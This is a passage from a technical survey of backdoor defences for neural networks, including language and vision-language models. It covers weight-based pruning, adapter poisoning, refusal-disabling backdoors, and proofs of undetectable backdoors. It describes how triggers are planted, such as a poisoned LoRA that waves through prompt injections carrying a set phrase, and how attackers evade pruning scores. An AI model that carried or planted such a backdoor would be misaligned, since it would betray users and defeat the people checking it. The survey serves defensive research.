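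A defender without images could try to set the caps from batch normalisation, since $\beta_k$ and $|\gamma_k|$ approximate the mean and standard deviation of the channel's output during training. A cap at $\beta_k+3|\gamma_k|$ would remove extreme values, but it would work less well at higher poisoning rates, because triggered training images raise both the mean and the standard deviation. The earlier toy channel outputs 0 on clean images and a fixed value on triggered ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its triggered output is almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap would reduce it. At 10%, the triggered output is exactly 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap would not change it.

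*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) needs no separate clean set because it picks out probably clean images from the poisoned training data and uses them to set the caps. This helps someone who trained the model, but not someone who only downloaded it.

### What a few clean images add

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the value of a small clean set. It tests a method called IMS with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, in 288 scenarios like those in Dunnett and colleagues' earlier survey.

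IMS learns a mask for removing the backdoor and an inverse mask that removes channels important to the normal task. Both masks keep the channels that both tasks need. For each clean image, IMS then looks for a change that makes the original network and the inverse-masked network give the same wrong answer. This change is likely to work through the backdoor, because the inverse-masked network has lost channels for the normal task. IMS uses these changes as substitute triggers and adjusts the mask until the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly.

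The table gives median results for 2, 10 and 100 images per class, in that order. Accuracy lost is a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Method | Attack success left (%) | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMS | 5.6, 4.7, 4.2 | 17.3, 9.8, 6.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5, 6.0, 12.4 | 3.2, 6.2, 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4, 25.2, 16.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| RNP | 71.1, 80.6, 80.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6, 4.8, 3.3 | 19.0, 3.6, 0.0 |

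Extra images mainly help IMS preserve accuracy on the normal task. With 2 images per class (20 in total on CIFAR-10), it left a median attack success of 5.6% but lost about a sixth of the original accuracy. With 100 per class, attack success was only slightly lower, but the accuracy loss was almost two-thirds smaller. The repaired network also recognised more triggered images correctly (the recovery difference ratio fell from 0.389 to 0.212).

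Clean images help some other methods less. RNP typically left attack success at about 80% with 100 images per class, and its median accuracy loss of zero suggests that it often pruned very little. IMS did better because it used the images to construct substitute triggers and test the mask against them, but it was still less reliable against Blended and SSBA. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM had lower attack success than IMS and no median loss of accuracy.

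*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) uses even less data, 0.1% of the clean set, which would be 50 images on CIFAR-10. The method widens the gap between the network's scores for the backdoor class and for the other classes, then prunes the channels associated with the backdoor. Yang reports that it works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The table compares the main alternatives to CLP.

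| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTBR | None | Backdoor neurons change most when the network unlearns noise | Left over 90% attack success in all eight ImageNet tests |
| Clean & Compact | None | Singular values show which parts of a layer are sensitive to triggers | Hardly affected WaNet, CTRL or GCB |
| LPP | None | Backdoor neurons have unusual sensitivity | Hardly affected SIG; left GCB at 69.4% |
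| MNP | Small clean set | Backdoor filters are larger than the normal task requires | Its weight penalty alone misses DFST and LIRA |
| Batch-normalisation score | Small clean set | Poisoned training images changed the stored statistics | No trace if the attacker edits the weights or replaces the statistics |
| UNIT | 5% of clean training data | Triggers produce unusually large activations | Cannot remove a trigger signal that stays below the caps |
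| IMS | 2 to 100 clean images per class | Substitute triggers work through the same channels as the real one | Less reliable on Blended and SSBA; loses much accuracy with very few images |

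## Weight-based pruning in transformers and language models

Zheng and colleagues designed CLP for convolutional networks, but most language and vision-language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (patches of an image or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Neither step produces feature maps, so a defender first has to decide which parts of the network to score and delete.

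### What counts as a neuron

In a transformer, the closest equivalent of a filter is the set of weights that computes one output number from a token's vector, usually stored as one row of a matrix. A row works like a 1×1 filter, so its CLP score is its Euclidean norm, and the reshaping shortcut causes no error.

Rows have different roles, however. Recent language models use a gated MLP, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, write as

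$$y=\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{in}}\big)W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's normalised vector and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. Each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from two sets of incoming weights, so a score based on one set can miss a unit whose other set is unusually strong. The outputs of $W_{\text{out}}$ are harder to treat as neurons, because every layer adds to the same token vector. Deleting one output removes this layer's contribution to one entry of the vector, but other layers still use that entry.

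Here too, a supplier can disguise a hidden unit by multiplying its weights in $W_{\text{in}}$ by $a$ and dividing its weights in $W_{\text{out}}$ by $a$.

An attention head is a larger unit than a channel. One set of its weights determines which tokens it reads, and another determines what it copies from them. CLP's formula gives no score for a whole head.

### Layer normalisation

CLP can merge batch normalisation with a convolution because the finished model uses stored means and variances. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which calculates both from the token's own vector $z$:

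$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to fold layer normalisation's scale $\gamma$, shift $\beta$ and mean subtraction into the next layer's weights, provided that the standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ is constant. In a real model, $\sigma(z)$ varies from token to token, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) notes that the model has to normalise each sample afresh. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) identifies RMSNorm as the other common type. RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction, but its divisor also varies from token to token.

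This does limited damage to CLP's ranking. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the part that cannot be folded as a single number per token, $1/\sigma(z)$, which multiplies the next layer's entire input. The factor is the same for every row in that layer, so it largely cancels when a defender compares the rows.

The missing statistics weaken CLP more. Layer normalisation stores no statistics from the training data, so it cannot raise the score of a channel that reacts only to a rare trigger, as batch normalisation can.

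Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed all layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. But the method needs fine-tuning data. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), replacing 25 normalisation layers with fixed ones that fold into the weights took 5,000 training steps and about 1.3 billion tokens, and a defender with that much text would have better options than CLP.

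### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

CLP's theory also assumes that every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has none if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values $0$, $m$ and $-m$. Attention scores each pair of tokens by their product and converts the scores into weights. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives every token equal weight and its output is the average, 0. If we increase the first token slightly, it gives more weight to $m$ and less to $-m$. Its output then changes at a rate of

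$$\frac{2m^2}{3}+\frac13$$

times the change in the input. The rate is 1 for $m=1$, 67 for $m=10$ and 6,667 for $m=100$, so no single constant covers every input.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews such local bounds, which grow with input size and sequence length. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed range, so a local bound applies in practice, although it may be very loose. The bound is also the same for every row of the MLP that follows, so it does not affect comparisons between those rows. The lack of a global constant therefore weakens CLP's theoretical justification more than its ranking of MLP rows.

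### CLP on vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of CLP on transformers. The tested models each have an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, using 3,000 examples, and 10% to 30% of them contain a trigger. When the input contains the trigger, the model's answer includes the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

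Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using image captioning and questions about images. Four of the attacks, including ISSBA (also called SSBA), come from image classification. The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, use a patch and insert the phrase into an otherwise ordinary answer. CLP pruned only the adapter, scoring each row by its length, with $u=1$. If the scores were Gaussian, this threshold would remove about 16% of the rows, far more than the usual $u=3$.

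Their own method, OrthoPurify, needs 64 clean examples and the public version of the adapter from before fine-tuning, so it is not data-free. The table shows attack success in per cent, except in the last three rows, which show average scores on clean inputs. Those scores measure similarity to human captions in the caption columns and accuracy in the question columns. Attack success was between 82% and 100% before any defence.

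| | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets after CLP | 59.77 | 4.10 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Blended after CLP | 51.76 | 94.34 | 96.29 | 93.36 |
| WaNet after CLP | 26.17 | 19.34 | 99.22 | 94.73 |
| ISSBA after CLP | 2.93 | 92.19 | 93.95 | 99.61 |
| TrojVLM after CLP | 50.59 | 4.30 | 99.80 | 98.24 |
| VLOOD after CLP | 0.98 | 84.77 | 96.29 | 100.00 |
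| Any of the six after OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean score, no defence | 120.8 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 84.1 |
| Clean score after CLP | 116.8 | 65.2 | 52.0 | 83.9 |
| Clean score after OrthoPurify | 126.8 | 71.3 | 62.6 | 83.5 |

On Qwen3-VL, CLP failed in all 12 cases. In the worst case, the TrojVLM model's caption score fell from 79.20 to 38.53 and the attack still succeeded 99.80% of the time. On LLaVA, CLP brought attack success below 5% in four cases, but the type of trigger did not predict which ones. It almost removed ISSBA and VLOOD from the captioning models but left both largely intact in the question-answering models. This pattern was roughly reversed for BadNets and TrojVLM.

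OrthoPurify works on the change that fine-tuning made to the adapter, $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{public}}$. The defender fine-tunes the public adapter for eight steps on the clean examples, which gives a second, harmless change. For each weight matrix, OrthoPurify takes the ten main directions of both changes (their leading right singular vectors) and looks for directions of the suspect change that lie more than 50° from the harmless one. If the columns of $D$ are those directions, the repaired matrix is

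$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^\top$$

This subtraction adjusts every row slightly and deletes none. In the BadNets captioning model, removing three directions that made up 3.4% of the change, measured by squared weights, reduced attack success to zero. Removing the three directions most similar to harmless fine-tuning took away 15.4% of the change but left attack success at 83.79%.

The singular values of the backdoored and harmless changes were almost identical, so the backdoor affected the direction of the change much more than its size. This is a problem for any score based on size. Individual rows may still have become longer, and CLP's successes on LLaVA suggest that some did.

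The comparison somewhat favours OrthoPurify because CLP used one threshold $u$ for every model and scored the adapter's weights rather than their change from the public version. Sweeping $u$ might have improved some LLaVA results, but it probably would not have helped the Qwen captioning models, where CLP had already deleted rows needed for the normal task.

### BadCLIP

In an earlier attack, *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) put the backdoor outside the main model, CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a small two-layer network that generates part of the text prompt from the image. They trained the trigger, a faint noise pattern, together with this network. Across 11 datasets, the attack succeeded 99.52% of the time on average for classes seen in training.

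Bai and colleagues then ran CLP at a range of thresholds on a model for Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. At every threshold where CLP removed the backdoor, clean accuracy also fell substantially. The exact thresholds are unclear because they write both that a smaller $u$ prunes more and that CLP removes the backdoor at $u>3$.

They also do not state which layers they pruned, and this affects how to interpret the result. If CLP pruned the encoders, it deleted parts of a model that the attacker had never touched, and one would expect some loss of accuracy. If it pruned only the prompt network, the result is stronger evidence that the backdoor and the normal task share the same units.

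Another of their experiments suggests that the attack relies heavily on the unchanged encoder. With the same prompt for every image, the attack still succeeded 95.31% of the time on classes seen in training, but only 2.21% on other classes. For the seen classes, the trigger must therefore exploit sensitivities that the public encoder already had, much as Narcissus uses features of the target class. Pruning the attacker's additions would not remove those sensitivities.

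### Are backdoors in language models localised?

Several studies with access to the trigger have found that some parts of a language model matter much more to the backdoor than others. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made individual attention heads in a few critical layers attend equally to all tokens, and attack success fell by 38.2% to 60.2%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified heads that shift their attention to the trigger, but this shift is visible only when the trigger is in the text. Neither paper shows that these heads have unusual weights.

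Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested pruning without using the trigger to choose what to remove. Their benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tried removing five things: attention heads, MLP layers, individual weights chosen by size across the whole model, individual weights chosen by size within each layer, and weights chosen at random. They pruned 10%, 50% or 90% and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

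For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, pruning 50% of the attention heads lowered average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and pruning 50% of the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. The models kept roughly three-quarters of their MMLU score. Pruning individual weights across the whole model lowered attack success to about 2%, but MMLU fell to around 30%, close to the score from random guessing.

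A second kind of backdoor makes the model's answers strongly negative in tone. At 50% structured pruning, its success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 58% to about 44%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability.

When the model's MMLU score fell from 58% to 44%, it kept about 58% of its advantage over guessing. The sentiment backdoor kept 57% of its success, so the two declined by about the same proportion. The refusal backdoors kept between a third and a half of their success, while the models kept 55% to 61% of their advantage over guessing. Pruning therefore weakened the refusal backdoors more than general ability, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

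Some of that fragility may also be unrelated to the backdoor's location. An attack on refusals counts as successful only if the model produces the harmful content, which a damaged model may be unable to do. The starting figure of 21% is also low, because the average includes many models in which the backdoor barely worked.

At 90% pruning, the sentiment backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. Another language model judged whether each answer was negative, and it may have misjudged the broken text. Measuring how often the model gives negative answers without the trigger at 90% pruning would settle this.

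None of the five strategies resembles CLP, since pruning by size normally removes the smallest weights. *ToxScreen* therefore tests whether these backdoors are concentrated in a few components, but not whether those components have outlying weights.

### Finding critical neurons with prompts

DeCNIP, Li and colleagues' method, finds a much smaller set of neurons, but it needs data. The defender uses 50 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to search for short token strings that make the model treat the harmful prompts like harmless ones. DeCNIP then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without those strings. It selects neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a small factor (the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1).

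This affected about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%. An ordinary pruning method left it at 29.86%, and fine-tuning for safety, the best of the seven alternatives, left it at 22.61%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on normal tasks.

The strings that the search found were mostly gibberish and bore little resemblance to the planted triggers. Similarly, the three gradient-based searches that Hughes and colleagues tested never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks. DeCNIP may therefore be finding neurons that help any jailbreak bypass refusals. That would explain why damping them also disables the real trigger, but damping them would do little against a backdoor that changes the tone of an answer. All four attacks in the DeCNIP experiments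 target refusals.

In the experiments, the search also relied on the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. It accepted a string only if the string reached 90% of that rate.

### Weight norms in low-rank adapters

Many people customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to the weights. For each weight matrix, the adapter stores two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is the change. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that teach Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to recognise prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in a user's text. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to make the model classify every injection containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

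Lelle then looked for signs of poisoning in the weights alone. The best measure calculates the size of the change to each of the 196 matrices,

$$n=\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. It then takes the standard deviation of the 196 values. This was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$) for four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for 30 poisoned ones, a perfect separation. Measures of whether a few singular values dominated the change did much worse, which fits the nearly identical singular values that Yang and colleagues found.

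Four clean adapters are too few to estimate the test's false alarm rate. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms in four would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%, at 95% confidence.

The result also depends on the base model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the measure ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The random seed used in training affected the measure more than the poison did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation was almost useless, but the average size of the changes separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. To set a threshold, a defender would therefore need data to train clean adapters for each base model.

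### Why detection is easier than pruning

A defender can detect a poisoned adapter by combining many small changes, none of which is conclusive alone. Suppose poisoning makes each of 1,000 rows 3% longer, while the lengths of ordinary rows have a standard deviation of 20%. No single row stands out, but if the rows vary independently, their average has a standard error of about 0.6%, so the 3% shift is almost five times that error. Averaging cannot remove variation that affects many rows together, which may be why the test failed on the 7B model, where the seed mattered so much.

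To prune, the defender has to identify the weights that cause the behaviour, and these may not be the weights that change most. In the 1.5B adapters, poisoning increased the changes to the gate matrices most, by 2.91% on average, and those to the MLP's output matrices by only 1.87%. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on triggered inputs and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the gate matrices' outputs in the best group of four layers lowered attack success from 73.3% to 10.0%, but replacing those of the MLP's output matrices, whose changes had grown less, lowered it to 3.3%. The experiment compared only one pair of adapters and required both the trigger and a clean adapter.

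Even a defender who can study the model's activations faces this problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model answer in French, and warns that a late-layer feature can appear important because it helps produce French text, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. Such a feature might still help detect the backdoor, but deleting it would damage the model's French and leave the backdoor in place.

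A defender who detects a poisoned adapter may not need to locate the backdoor within it. The base model is a separate file, so the defender can discard the adapter and train or download another.

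## What theory says about finding a backdoor from the model alone

Weight-based scores find some backdoors and miss others. Theoretical results so far indicate that no score can find every backdoor unless the defender also assumes something about the data, the attacker or the task.

### What it would mean to identify a backdoor

Training involves random choices, so the same procedure can produce many different models. Let $P$ be the distribution of the parameters $\theta$ that an honest trainer produces, and $Q$ the distribution that an attacker produces. A test is any rule that reads $\theta$ and either raises an alarm or does not. CLP becomes a test if the defender raises an alarm whenever a channel scores above the cut-off. The advantage of a test $T$ is the share of backdoored models it catches minus its rate of false alarms:

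$$\mathrm{Adv}(T)=\Pr_{\theta\sim Q}[T(\theta)=\text{alarm}]-\Pr_{\theta\sim P}[T(\theta)=\text{alarm}]$$

The largest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If this distance is 0.02, a test that raises an alarm on 1% of honest models can catch at most 3% of backdoored ones. To detect a backdoor from the parameters, the defender needs $P$ and $Q$ to be far apart and a test that can exploit the difference in a reasonable amount of time.

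A defender without data also does not know $P$, so they need one test that works for every honest training set the supplier might have used. No such test exists if the attacker's $Q$ matches the $P$ of some honest training set.

Besides detecting a backdoor, a defender may want to reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, or to remove the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) treats these as distinct problems, and solving one does not necessarily solve the others.

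### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the trained model towards "cat". A model could also learn this association from an unpoisoned dataset that happened to contain many cats in hats.

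Their other examples work without poisoning. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, deer antlers make a model more likely to answer "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues mainly consider defenders who search a training set for poisoned images, but the argument also applies to a defender who has only the weights. Suppose an attacker added the hats to one training set, while the hats in another occurred naturally. If the two sets contain the same images and labels, training produces the same distribution of weights, so $P=Q$ and every test has an advantage of zero.

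The argument rests on examples and does not show that common attacks are hard to find. Few innocent datasets have the same 3×3 pattern in the corner of thousands of unrelated pictures, all labelled "aeroplane". A defender who rules out such datasets can treat a detector for that pattern as suspicious, but is then making an assumption about the data.

Some defenders may not care whether anyone planted the weakness, and would want to fix the tennis ball problem too. But they could not simply delete the channels responsible, because the model needs them to recognise tennis balls.

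Khaddaj and colleagues found hidden assumptions behind the defences they reviewed. Some defences assume that triggered and clean images form separate groups inside the network, some that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. An attacker can design a backdoor that violates any one of these assumptions. CLP instead assumes that training stores the trigger in a few unusually sensitive channels.

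### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the success of the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat". For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin in favour of the given label on images with that feature, when exactly $k$ training images have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

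$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose $p$ training images carry the trigger, and the defender trains many models on random subsets that each contain a share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that, for some $\delta>0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p)\;\ge\;\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that $p$ images have. The reasoning is that an effective backdoor must raise $g$ from a low value at $k=0$ to a high one at $k=p$, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between.

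However, it need not rise steeply at $\alpha p$. In one of eight CIFAR-10 settings, with 5% of the images poisoned, half of the training data was enough for the backdoor to reach full effect, so one more poisoned image changed almost nothing and the assumption failed. The assumption held when Khaddaj and colleagues used subsets with 30% of the data.

Their method estimates how much each training image affects each prediction, which required training 100,000 networks per setting. It then looks for a group of images that strongly reinforce one another, removes them and retrains the model. In all eight settings, the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean ones. In one setting, accuracy on triggered images had been 10.67% before the defence.

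Both the method and the definition of strength require the training set. Strength measures how the model would change if the training images were different, and a single set of weights does not contain that information.

### What an attacker can hide through labels

If an attacker plants a backdoor by mislabelling training examples, the network has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. Kaneko uses this to prove a limit on how well the attacker can hide the rule. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggered inputs, a defender who holds $m$ such examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good detector. So the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

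Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. For that rule, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

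Besides access to the weights, the theorem assumes that the rule enters the model only through labels, which excludes attacks such as DFBA that write the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a data-free defender lacks.

Kaneko also tried to obtain those examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of $k$ secret strings that all had to appear in the text. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's answers served as the labels. For $k$ up to 2, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. For $k$ from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and at $k = 10$ most runs failed. But the search looked for inputs that produced the attacker's chosen phrase, so the defender had to know that phrase. With an image classifier, a defender could instead try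 each class in turn.

None of this shows that the channels a poisoned backdoor relies on have unusual weights. The theorem concerns reconstruction, and even a rule that is easy to learn from examples might not make any single channel's weights stand out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An attacker who controls more than the labels can hide a backdoor much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that tampering with the random numbers used in training can be enough to hide a backdoor, even from a defender who has all the weights, the training data and those random numbers.

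The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and training changes only the output weights. One version uses cosines as the non-linear step and the other uses ReLU. In the cosine version, making the same small change to any input reverses the answer of a yes-or-no classifier.

"Undetectable" here means that every polynomial-time test for telling the distributions $P$ and $Q$ apart has a negligible advantage over guessing, even if the distributions differ. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the problem's size. Undetectability depends on unproven assumptions. The cosine version is undetectable if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The ReLU version is undetectable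 if it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected points.

If the assumptions hold, no efficiently computable score can separate the backdoored networks from the honestly trained ones. Spectral norms, row lengths and Lipschitz bounds would all have almost the same distribution in both groups. A cut-off that flags 1% of the honestly trained networks would flag almost exactly 1% of the backdoored ones.

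In the cosine version, nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor, but the secret gives its holder no real advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as the attacker's.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a backdoor that works in any classifier, but they prove it undetectable only to someone who can query the model and not read its weights. Someone who can read the weights might easily notice the added part but, assuming secure digital signatures exist, could not feasibly find an input that activates it.

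### Backdoors that no test at all can detect

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a stronger kind of undetectability for networks that can have many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ values, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they cannot stretch or shrink differences by too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

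For these networks, the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound limits every test, however long it runs, and needs no cryptographic assumption. With a million inputs and $m=100$, a test's advantage would be at most about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A simple test on the weights comes close to this limit. It sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, and the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the total for an honest model averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers the average by about 100.

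Scoring individual rows by length, as CLP does for a fully connected layer, works even worse. A row's squared length averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 140, and the backdoor lowers the average by about 1. CLP also flags rows that are too long, whereas the backdoor makes rows shorter on average.

The attacks that researchers have tested CLP against send pictures to a target class. This backdoor instead lets the attacker change an input considerably while the output stays almost the same, so an altered picture might still pass as a match for the original. Bogdanov and colleagues need cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody without the secret can efficiently find such pairs of inputs.

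### How far these networks are from ordinary ones

In both white-box results, the first layer stays random, whereas ordinary training changes it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive further training.

The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study differ from ordinary image classifiers in other ways too. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 expands 3,072 input values into 65,536 rather than compressing them. Plain ReLU violates the bi-Lipschitz condition because it maps all negative values to zero, although the leaky ReLU variant satisfies it. Classifiers also usually violate the condition at the end, where they compress many features into a few class scores.

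Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of features. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 values, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. A bound of that size would still allow a very good test for the backdoor. They leave the exact distance at practical sizes for future work.

These theorems rule out a weight-only score with a guarantee that holds for every architecture and every attacker. They do not imply that a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 is hard to find, and CLP has removed several such backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves expect that data poisoning usually fails to produce undetectable backdoors. Theoretical results may be getting closer to covering ordinary networks, since Bogdanov and colleagues cite another 2026 result that extends computational undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers.

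### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that they cannot detect, for example by training a new model on trusted data. If a backdoor is undetectable, CLP will prune clean and backdoored models in much the same way, but this similarity alone does not determine whether the backdoor survives the pruning.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands without checking for germs. They call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier provides, backdoored or not.

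Their simplest method is for tasks in which the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks a random line through $x^*$ and two random points on it, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ from $x^*$ in the same direction. The defender asks the model $f$ about those two points and extrapolates back to $x^*$:

$$y^*=\frac{t_2f(x_1)-t_1f(x_2)}{t_2-t_1}$$

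The defender chooses the points so that each one by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably accurate even if the attacker has corrupted the answer at $x^*$. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

This method uses no labelled examples, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input values $n$. But when $n$ is large, the two points usually lie far from $x^*$ and close to each other, so small errors grow by a factor proportional to $n$. Guaranteeing a final error below $\delta$ requires the model's error on most inputs to be below $\delta/(20n)$. For 3,072 input values, that limit is about $\delta/61{,}000$. A refined version needs much less precision, but it uses labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

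Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. All of these methods query the model and ignore its weights. Their security depends only on an assumption about the true relation between inputs and labels, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs fits any of these classes, so the methods can't directly replace CLP.

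Two better-known ways of neutralising a backdoor have weaker guarantees. The first is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this works if the correct answer varies smoothly and the noise is larger than the trigger. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. The second is fine-tuning, which can fail because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training procedure.

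A defender could also leave the backdoor in the model and reject triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computation is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computation, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Kaneko points out that this impossibility depends on the attacker choosing the model's function directly, which an attacker who only poisons labels cannot do.

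### An attacker who expects the score

Xu, Liu and colleagues found that when an attacker anticipated CLP's score, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed near 87% after pruning. Any fixed, public score is weaker evidence when the attacker anticipates it.

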